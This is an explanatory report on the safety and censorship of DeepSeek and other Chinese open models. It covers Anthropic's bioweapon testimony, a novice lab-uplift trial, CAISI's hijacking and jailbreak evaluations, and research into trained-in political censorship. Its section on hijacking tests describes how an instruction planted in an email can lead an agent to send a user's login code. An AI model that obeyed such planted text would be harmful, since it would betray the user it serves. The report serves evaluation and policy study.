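ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* collected Chinese commentators' reactions to Amodei's remarks, mostly from the social network WeChat. One account agreed that AI safety matters but warned against people who use it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another accused Amodei of double standards for calling DeepSeek unsafe while lobbying to cut off its chips and inviting its engineers to work in America. A third thought his argument quietly shifted the blame for AI risk onto China by implying that America could be careful if China weren't catching up.

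The suspicion also appeared outside China. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* noted that both companies had warned the White House about R1, but neither had mentioned that open models threaten their business of selling access to closed ones.

Amodei had answered some of this in advance. He told Schneider that he objected to authoritarian governments, not Chinese people, and that it made little commercial difference whether a rival released its weights, since customers choose the stronger model. His remarks address open weights but not the main charge, because in the same interview he described DeepSeek as a new competitor among the few companies able to build such models.

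Steven Adler, who used to lead tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, addressed the charge more directly in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025). He concedes that Anthropic "obviously has some incentive to say this", but asks readers to consider what would follow if the warning were true. That is a reason to take the warning seriously, though it isn't evidence that the warning is accurate.

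The better reply is that Anthropic also reported findings against its own interest. It told legislators that DeepSeek's models created no materially new risk, that Anthropic's own models knew far more about pandemic pathogens, and that Anthropic's models failed to refuse about half of the concerning questions. A company that only wanted to frighten legislators about a rival would hardly have told them this. DeepSeek's own evaluation, in which R1 without its filter rarely refused, also supports Anthropic's account.

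The charge is stronger against the policy Anthropic recommended alongside its findings. When Stevens asked what Congress should do about models that lack safeguards, Clark first suggested keeping DeepSeek from getting the computing infrastructure it needs "to surpass U.S. AI developers". Export controls might delay a more dangerous successor, but they don't affect the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded, and they would help Anthropic commercially even if R1 refused every question. Clark's proposal that the government test foreign and domestic models alike fits the evidence better.

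Anthropic's figures also have a weakness unrelated to motive, which is that neither DeepSeek nor an independent laboratory can repeat the test. The company keeps its questions private, and Clark argues that it must, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. The argument is reasonable, and publishing good questions about weaponization would carry its own risk.

### Willing, correct and useful

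Reports on R1 and weapons often don't distinguish whether the model will answer from whether the answer is correct or how much risk it adds, and refusal rates measure only the first.

Clark's testimony contains separate evidence on whether the models' answers were correct. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the original R1 scored about 17 out of 100 and R1-0528 about 22. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 and Claude Sonnet 4 more than 80. On most of Anthropic's other biodefence tests, R1-0528 did no better than a Claude model from October 2024.

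The one exception was the hardest questions in one weaponization test, where the R1 and Claude models all beat human experts, and the R1 models also beat the newest Claude models. Refusals might explain part of this, because a model that declines to answer usually scores nothing, but Clark doesn't say how the test counted them. He also wrote that a foreign model that outscored the best American ones on Anthropic's tests would deserve attention from national security officials. R1 did so on this subset, but he calls the result only "interesting". He doesn't give the number of questions or the scores, so readers can't tell whether the result was due to chance.

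A model that refuses more often can still give out more correct information. Suppose, for illustration, that each model's pandemic-pathogen score were the chance that its answer to one of Clark's 24 questions was correct. On one pass through the questions, R1-0528 would answer 20 and get four or five right, while Claude Sonnet 4 would answer about half and get nine or ten right, about twice as many. This estimate is crude because the scores come from different questions. It also ignores the unlimited retries available to someone with a private copy of R1, though most of the extra answers would be wrong.

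Research on other systems has also found that models that refuse more often are not reliably safer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites the benchmark SPIKE-Bench, in which language models wrote protein sequences. How often a model refused was a poor guide to how risky its sequences were.

Enkrypt AI's best-known example shows that a model can answer willingly and correctly and still add almost nothing. In its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), the company rated R1's risk of producing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content as high, and claimed that R1 was three and a half times as likely to produce it as OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3 Opus. As evidence, it described a detailed answer about how mustard gas reacts with DNA, which it called "a clear biosecurity threat".

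Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* repeated the warning and said that scientists have studied these reactions for years. Pharmacology students learn about them too, because chemical relatives of mustard gas were among the first cancer drugs. The answer explains why mustard gas injures people, but it doesn't help anyone obtain, make or spread it, as a malicious person would need to do to use it as a weapon. A model that refused to discuss the subject would inconvenience students and doctors without hindering a poisoner.

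An answer of this kind could still matter. A chatbot can gather and organize scattered facts and correct a reader's misunderstanding, and a fact that is public in principle may take a novice weeks to find. To measure this extra help, called uplift, researchers have to compare how people with and without a model do on the same task.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a real laboratory whether language models help novices. Most of the team came from Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could use language models; AI tools were blocked for the other. Over eight weeks in the summer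 of 2025, each person had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of tasks without a protocol or a teacher. The tasks modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a laboratory virus carrying a fluorescent protein in place of a dangerous one. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance could produce, and two more successes in the model group would have reversed it.

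Nobody in the trial used a DeepSeek model. Hong and colleagues allowed only models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, chosen for their scores on biology benchmarks, and blocked those of every other company. The permitted models included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which had done far better than R1 on most of Anthropic's biology tests. The trial ran them without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so in that respect participants were in much the same position as someone with a private copy of R1. If those models gave novices little help, R1 probably would have given them no more, though this is an inference from the test scores that nobody has checked in a laboratory.

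The trial left open the possibility that the models helped. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. In an analysis added after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. People with models also got further through the tasks, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

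The transcripts suggest why the advantage was small. The models could give participants step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents when they had to choose DNA fragments. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, opinions of the models fell among participants who had access to them and rose among those who didn't.

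The low success rate is also the trial's main weakness. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and a separate panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Readers can conclude that the models didn't turn many novices into competent virologists, but the models may still have given some help.

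The design also leaves out parts of the real problem, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a criminal would have to acquire. But the participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading Western AI developers, whose members might welcome a reassuring result. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the team registered its main measure in advance.

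### What newer open models know

Amodei had said that models might become dangerous later in 2025 or in 2026. In May 2025, less than four months after the interview, his company, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against CBRN misuse and described this as a precaution. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, Anthropic said its models' knowledge had improved to the point where "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible. This is a weaker claim than saying the model could help someone build a weapon. The trial that summer, which included the same model without its filters, found no large effect on novices.

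Adler argued that the precaution would matter less than imitation by other developers. DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model four months after that model's preview. He expected others to match Claude Opus 4 in a similar time, and some of them to publish the weights. He said he might be wrong, because few people want to kill with a disease and materials may be harder to get than knowledge.

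Open models now score well above human experts on a test of virology knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with a new model called Beam, compares 13 models on the Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists wrote the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Human experts score 21.1%. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 56.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52%, and Kimi K3 and K2.6, from China's Moonshot AI, each scored 50.5%. On a companion test about human pathogens, GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max each scored 60%.

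These scores can't be compared with the 22 points that Anthropic gave R1-0528, because the questions differ. But they show that a DeepSeek model now scores about two and a half times as high as the experts on a test of practical virology. Some of that lead may not reflect real ability, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that scores rise when test questions resemble text in a model's training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that accuracy with refusals left out should be read alongside the raw accuracy and the refusal rate.

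A high score on such a test doesn't necessarily mean a model will be useful in the lab. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly because they scored well on the same virology test, but novices who used them still failed at the core tasks as often as everyone else. The researchers suggest that experts wrote the questions in expert vocabulary, and that novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

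That explanation is reassuring only about novices. A trained biologist knows what to ask, can spot a wrong sequence and already has a laboratory, and the trial doesn't show how much an open model would help such a person. The suspected misuse that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved people with this kind of training, who were using Claude rather than DeepSeek. According to Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company shut down research by several scientists because it couldn't tell whether their purpose was legitimate.

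## The US government's evaluation and later tests of Chinese open models

The loudest warnings about R1 in early 2025 came from companies that sold security products or competed with DeepSeek. On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body within the standards institute NIST, published its own comparison. It concluded that DeepSeek's models were less capable than the best American ones, cost more for the same work and were far more vulnerable to attacks. Later tests reversed the finding on cost and narrowed some of the others.

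### What CAISI compared

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to test leading Chinese models and publish the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center must also assess how widely people are adopting foreign AI and what security flaws and "malign foreign influence" might come with it.

CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release, according to a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department. The official wrote in Just Security, an American online journal of law and policy, that the results then sat for months while the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. If so, the government already had its own results when newspapers were quoting Cisco's test of 50 prompts.

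The published evaluation covered DeepSeek's original R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the developers' APIs. That can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of the other three. DeepSeek's scores therefore come from downloaded copies with no filter around them.

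### How a hijacking test works

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by opening a mailbox, editing a calendar or running a program. Agent hijacking means making an agent follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. The user is the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is trying to make the model misbehave.

CAISI had practised such tests with AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank.

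1. The user's task. The tester gives the agent an ordinary job, such as summarising the morning's emails, and the tools to do it.
2. The planted instruction. One of the emails contains an instruction that the user never gave and would not want, such as sending a login code to a stranger.
3. The action. The agent reads the email while doing its job. It may treat the instruction as part of the text to be summarised, or it may obey and use its tools to send the code. The mailbox, the code and the stranger are all simulated, so nobody suffers any harm.
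4. The score. The tester checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. The attack success rate here is the share of scenarios in which it did.

Models are vulnerable because they receive both the user's request and the contents of the email as text. Only training, or some control outside the model, makes them follow the request but not any instructions in the email.

The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a later version of the test, in which the center tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model. It used one set of scenarios to pick the most effective attack for each attacker's goal and hiding place, then measured that attack's success on another set so that lucky successes in the first would not inflate the score.

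### The security results

NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, or passed on the user's login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

The American frontier group was GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI also tested gpt-oss and found it at least as robust as every DeepSeek model, but the 12-fold figure doesn't include it.

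Rates for particular attacks show the scale of the problem better than a ratio, since 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% both give a factor of 12. Ticong wrote that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts in one set of tests, while the leading American model produced none. Letting a DeepSeek agent read email from strangers would have been a serious risk.

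The American models were safer but still vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model. The models differed sharply in how often attacks succeeded, and attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A benchmark that uses a fixed list of known attacks can therefore make a model look safer than it would be against determined attackers.

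In the jailbreak test, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The requests covered harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, whereas Cisco's program had searched for a jailbreak for each request. CAISI also tested gpt-oss, an open-weight American model, in this part of the evaluation. It reported that the DeepSeek models helped with a majority of the requests, while neither gpt-oss nor the frontier models did.

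### Capability, cost and downloads

In December 2025, CAISI reprinted many of its capability scores in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer open-weight model from Moonshot AI that it had tested in November. The table gives CAISI's figures for the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
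| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 | 83.8 |
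| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 | 84.3 |

NIST said the best American model solved "over 20% more" software and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. That is a relative figure. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in published software, the American model scored 66.7 and V3.1 scored 54.8, a relative difference of 22%. On the two cyber benchmarks, the best American model solved more than 80% more tasks. On general knowledge, the models were almost level.

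DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on six of the eight benchmarks and lost only on the cyber ones. Both are free to download, so a developer who wanted to run a model privately had to choose between a more capable DeepSeek model and an American one that was harder to hijack. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick's summary, that "American AI dominates", omits this tradeoff.

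CAISI compared the cost of V3.1 with that of a smaller American model of similar performance, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5-mini. The American model cost 35% less on average across the 13 performance benchmarks. MeriTalk (2025), which covers government technology, reported this as DeepSeek costing 35% more, but if one model costs 35% less than another, the second costs 54% more. The 35% figure includes the cost of failed attempts and of the extra tokens a wordy model produces, so a model with a low price per token can still cost more to use.

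Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, the month R1 came out, when few people outside the field had heard of the company. CAISI later reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a month after its release, had 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same point, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. This means gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1 had.

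### Politics, private tests and unequal comparisons

Eric Hartford, who makes open models with their refusals removed, wrote the most detailed attack on the evaluation, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He calls the evaluation a political hit piece and accuses the government of protecting American companies that charge for access to their models.

Lutnick presented the work in political terms, as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested only three models from one company, so the results can't support a judgement about foreign AI in general, or even about other Chinese models. The choice of American models also mattered. MeriTalk pointed out that CAISI left out Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which other people had found producing misinformation and hateful language.

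But the framing doesn't show that the measurements are wrong, and CAISI's later conduct suggests that it also publishes findings that don't suit the secretary. In 2026 it reported that a new DeepSeek model was cheaper to use than its American counterpart, and that a Chinese open model had resisted every public hijacking attack in its test. Political pressure is more likely to have affected which models CAISI tested and when it published. If the former official's account is right, the delayed R1 results are an example.

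Hartford also objects that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else can check. The complaint is fair, though private questions are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. CAISI's April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro may show why that matters. The model scored 7 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 34 points below it on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language.

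A private test biased against Chinese models could produce the same pattern, but two results are evidence against that explanation. V4 Pro slightly outscored the American GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench, 44% to 41%. It also scored 33 points below GPT-5.5 on the non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, which CAISI doesn't control. The best check on the jailbreak result is DeepSeek's own report, in which R1 without its filter gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbroken questions. Any laboratory could check the hijacking result by running AgentDojo on the downloaded weights.

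The strongest criticism is that CAISI compared open weights with closed services, which can have filters that a downloaded copy lacks. Hartford says that CAISI should have included other open models, such as Meta's Llama, and that open models generally have fewer safeguards than closed ones.

He overlooks gpt-oss in this argument, although he says elsewhere, without giving figures, that it is "hilariously easy to jailbreak". Gpt-oss also lacks filters, so CAISI's results for it show that missing filters can't explain the whole gap. But gpt-oss is only one open model, and Llama 3.1 complied with 48 of Cisco's 50 requests. An evaluation that included Llama 3.1 would probably have shown that DeepSeek's weakness under jailbreaks was common among open models of the time. The 8% and 12-fold figures are useful to a company choosing between a private copy of DeepSeek and an account with OpenAI, but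 they are a poor guide to how well DeepSeek trained its model compared with other developers who publish weights.

Hartford also invites readers to run DeepSeek on their own computer, watch the network traffic and see that the weights send nothing anywhere. He is right that they don't, which matters for privacy, but the argument is misleading about hijacking. An agent has tools that do send things, and a hijacked agent on a private computer could email a password to a thief as easily as one running in Hangzhou.

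### The gap in capability since 2025

Neither of CAISI's next two evaluations of Chinese models reported any hijacking or jailbreak results. Its 12 December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability, censorship and downloads. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1.

On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability and cost. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The model was again the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

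To arrive at a single figure, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The researchers find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then put ability on a scale where every 200 points multiply the odds of success by about three. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

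CAISI estimated the lag by identifying when American models had reached V4 Pro's level, and it chose GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, as the match. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro level with models about two months old. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which makes it less likely that it chose them to widen the gap. Even so, the estimate depends on the tasks tested, and V4 Pro was nearly level in mathematics but far behind in cyber work and abstract puzzles.

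The new evaluation contradicted the old one's message on cost. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found of similar ability and price. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The earlier 35% claim was about V3.1 in September 2025 and does not apply to DeepSeek today.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), had cyber skills about equal to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder noted the institute's warning that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.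 CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, fits the four-to-seven-month range. It placed the model level with Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, a gap of four months, and with GPT-5.2 overall, a gap of six.

UK AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 within days of its release. The main exercise in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route to the end, so success shows that the model can attack a small, poorly protected system once somebody has given it a way in.

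A second exercise tested whether models could write working attacks on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of 41 flaws. Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed.

### Whether safeguards improved

DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro, refuses plain requests far more often than R1 did. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested it for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4 Pro blocked every direct request. In DeepSeek's own test, R1 refused 5.6% of plain questions and gave unsafe answers to a quarter. FAR.AI's questions were probably more extreme, which would account for part of the difference.

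The improvement disappeared under jailbreaks. Struppek and colleagues succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts in every subject, using attacks that took little skill, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek had also not fixed a weakness already publicly known from an earlier model. The team used DeepSeek's own API, so any filter the company runs there did not stop the attacks. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's claim that the filter cut R1's unsafe answers under jailbreaks to 4.3%, unless the filter doesn't cover the API or fails against attacks that DeepSeek didn't try.

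GLM-5.2 did better when CAISI returned to security testing in July 2026, with V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 among the Chinese models for comparison. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI worded this conclusion cautiously, having run the search with only one attacker's goal and one place to hide the attack.

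CAISI also wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious purpose, and tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even under the most effective jailbreak. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. Measuring the quality of the answers as well as the refusals is better than measuring the attack success rate alone.

CAISI also gave the same model ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software step by step, without stating a malicious purpose, and it never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused 30% of such tasks could still refuse none of the ten. But Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting such work either. Security professionals do this work legitimately, so a developer who trained a model to refuse it outright would lose those customers. American companies can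 add filters to their services and give approved customers more freedom, but a company that publishes its weights can't tell its users apart.

GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones, and its answers were more detailed than theirs. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the answers may have been wrong. It tested the American models with their makers' filters on and the Chinese models with none, arguing that this is how people would use them.

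There is less evidence on Alibaba's Qwen models. In July 2026 a Qwen3.5 model scored 81.1 on the security index in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 78.5 and well behind Claude Sonnet 5 at 93.1. F5 sells security products, and GPT-5.5's score had risen 13 points since June, so a lead of under three points means little. Still, the scores suggest that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how well it resists attack.

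Huawei and Zhejiang University modified R1 to try to make it safer and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Ticong reports that Huawei claims it blocks nearly all common threats. Anyone can still download the original R1.

The value of safety training in an open model depends on whom it protects. Someone who wants help with a crime can remove the model's refusals, as CAISI acknowledges in its assessment of GLM-5.2, and CAISI's scores measure only how far a person can get by wording requests cleverly. Resistance to hijacking protects the person running the agent, who has good reason to keep it. GLM-5.2's gains in hijacking resistance should therefore last after people download the model, while its refusals may not.

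## Censorship and Chinese government narratives in the models

In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI also counted "CCP narratives", its term for inaccurate or misleading claims that match the Chinese Communist Party's positions. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American models did. Other testers have put R1's censorship at 85% or close to 100%. All these figures bear on the claim that R1 spreads propaganda, but the testers counted different behaviour. A model may refuse to discuss a topic, recite the state's position when asked about it, or work that position into an answer about something else. Researchers have shown beyond reasonable doubt that R1 refuses and recites. The evidence that DeepSeek's models bring up Beijing's views unprompted is newer and more limited.

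### The filter and the weights

The filter that replaced Meyer's Tiananmen answer with an apology also deleted other political answers. Fortune (2025) saw R1's account of abuses against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China's Xinjiang region, disappear in the same way on DeepSeek's website and app. The German broadcaster DW saw R1's answers about Tiananmen disappear in both Chinese and English.

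DeepSeek also blocked political content in its API. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers used the API in February and March 2025 to ask R1 for comments on 646 politically sensitive topics, all but two written in Chinese. The API sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

Testers can tell a service's filter from censorship trained into the model by running the downloaded weights on hardware that DeepSeek doesn't control and asking the same questions. Any censorship that remains comes from the weights. *R1dacted*, by Ali Naseh and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Northeastern University and the censorship monitor GFW Report, describes such a comparison for QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model. The downloaded copy refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive questions, while the same model on Alibaba's website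 was much stricter. Nearly all of QwQ's censorship was therefore in the service, whereas R1 was censored in both the service and the weights.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that a 2023 government directive requires Chinese AI developers to keep their models to "core socialist values", which in practice means supporting the ruling party's account of events. Strict content rules like this one push Chinese providers towards filters. Neither filters nor training catches everything, so a cautious company has a reason to use both.

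Training of this kind can take little data. *R1dacted* describes training a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, then repeating the training with a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan mixed in. Thirty were enough to make the model censor its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). Its scores in mathematics and science barely changed, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the difference. The experiment shows that a developer could produce the behaviour with a tiny share of its training data, but it doesn't show how DeepSeek trained R1.

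### What Promptfoo counted

On 28 January 2025 the security company Promptfoo published the first large count of prompts that R1 censored. Webster's *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* describes 1,360 prompts, about 20 for each sensitive topic, which the company wrote partly by hand and partly with software. R1 censored 1,156 of them, or about 85%. The Washington Times mistakenly reported 1,156 as the number of prompts asked.

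Most of the censored replies were not ordinary refusals. When asked how to get around media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei, for example, R1 wrote a paragraph claiming that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. Webster noticed that R1 skipped its reasoning before such replies, so he counted every reply without written reasoning as censored.

This shortcut can overcount. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested it on 300 replies from the 70-billion-parameter distilled model. Nearly all the refusals lacked reasoning, but only 60% of the replies without reasoning were refusals. The rest included short answers to harmless questions and longer answers that followed the official Chinese position. The error was probably smaller in Promptfoo's test, because nearly all the questions were political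 and Promptfoo also meant to count replies that recited the party line.

Promptfoo's choice of questions is a bigger problem, because many of them asked for help with something harmful or illegal that happened to involve China. *R1dacted* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83% of a 1,156-prompt version of the set, so at most about 200 of those prompts can show censorship peculiar to R1. Promptfoo also sent its questions through OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that host models, so its test alone could not show whether a refusal came from the model's weights or a host's filter.

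*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) controls for ordinary caution by pairing 32 questions about China with similar Western ones, matching Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University and Xinjiang with the American internment of Japanese people. In 29 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese question and answered the Western one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 questions. With 20 models in the comparison, "at least one" is a low bar, so the result mainly shows that the questions can detect censorship, not how much any single model censors. It does rule out general caution about massacres and internment camps as the full explanation for the Chinese models' behavior.

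### R1 without DeepSeek's filter

*R1dacted* dealt with Promptfoo's problem by discarding every prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or a small Llama model flagged as unsafe. The prompts came from Reddit, Twitter and questions written by GPT-4o, and the final set kept the 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of these cases and refused outright in only 2.7%, so a test that looked only for apologies would have missed nearly all the censorship.

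They then put the same prompts to other models and translated them for R1.

| Model | Share of the 10,030 prompts censored |
|---|---|
| R1, in English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1, in Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, in Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, in Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% |
| Six distilled models | 0.15–0.30% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 0.13% |

R1's 100% censorship rate in English is uninformative because the researchers chose prompts that R1 had censored in English. The selection also favours every other model in the table, since a question that V3 censored and R1 answered could not have been included. To avoid this bias, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 on 66 subjects and more than 90% on 86. The rate was lowest, at two-thirds, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that ended in famine. A person running the full R1 privately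 and asking directly about these subjects would nearly always have got the state's version.

However, the researchers found no sign of censorship when they tested R1 indirectly, by having it summarise and translate 1,965 articles that Chinese censors had removed from the internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. A newsroom that used R1 only for translation might not have noticed its censorship of direct questions.

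The small distilled models, which could run on a home computer, seem nearly free of censorship in the table, but Rager and colleagues found otherwise for the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. They used software that repeatedly prompted the model to list subjects it shouldn't discuss, then tested whether it refused them. It refused requests about Taiwan, Xinjiang, human rights and the Chinese political system, among others. They counted a subject as refused only if the model declined at least three of six requests about it. The two teams used different questions, and nobody has reconciled their results.

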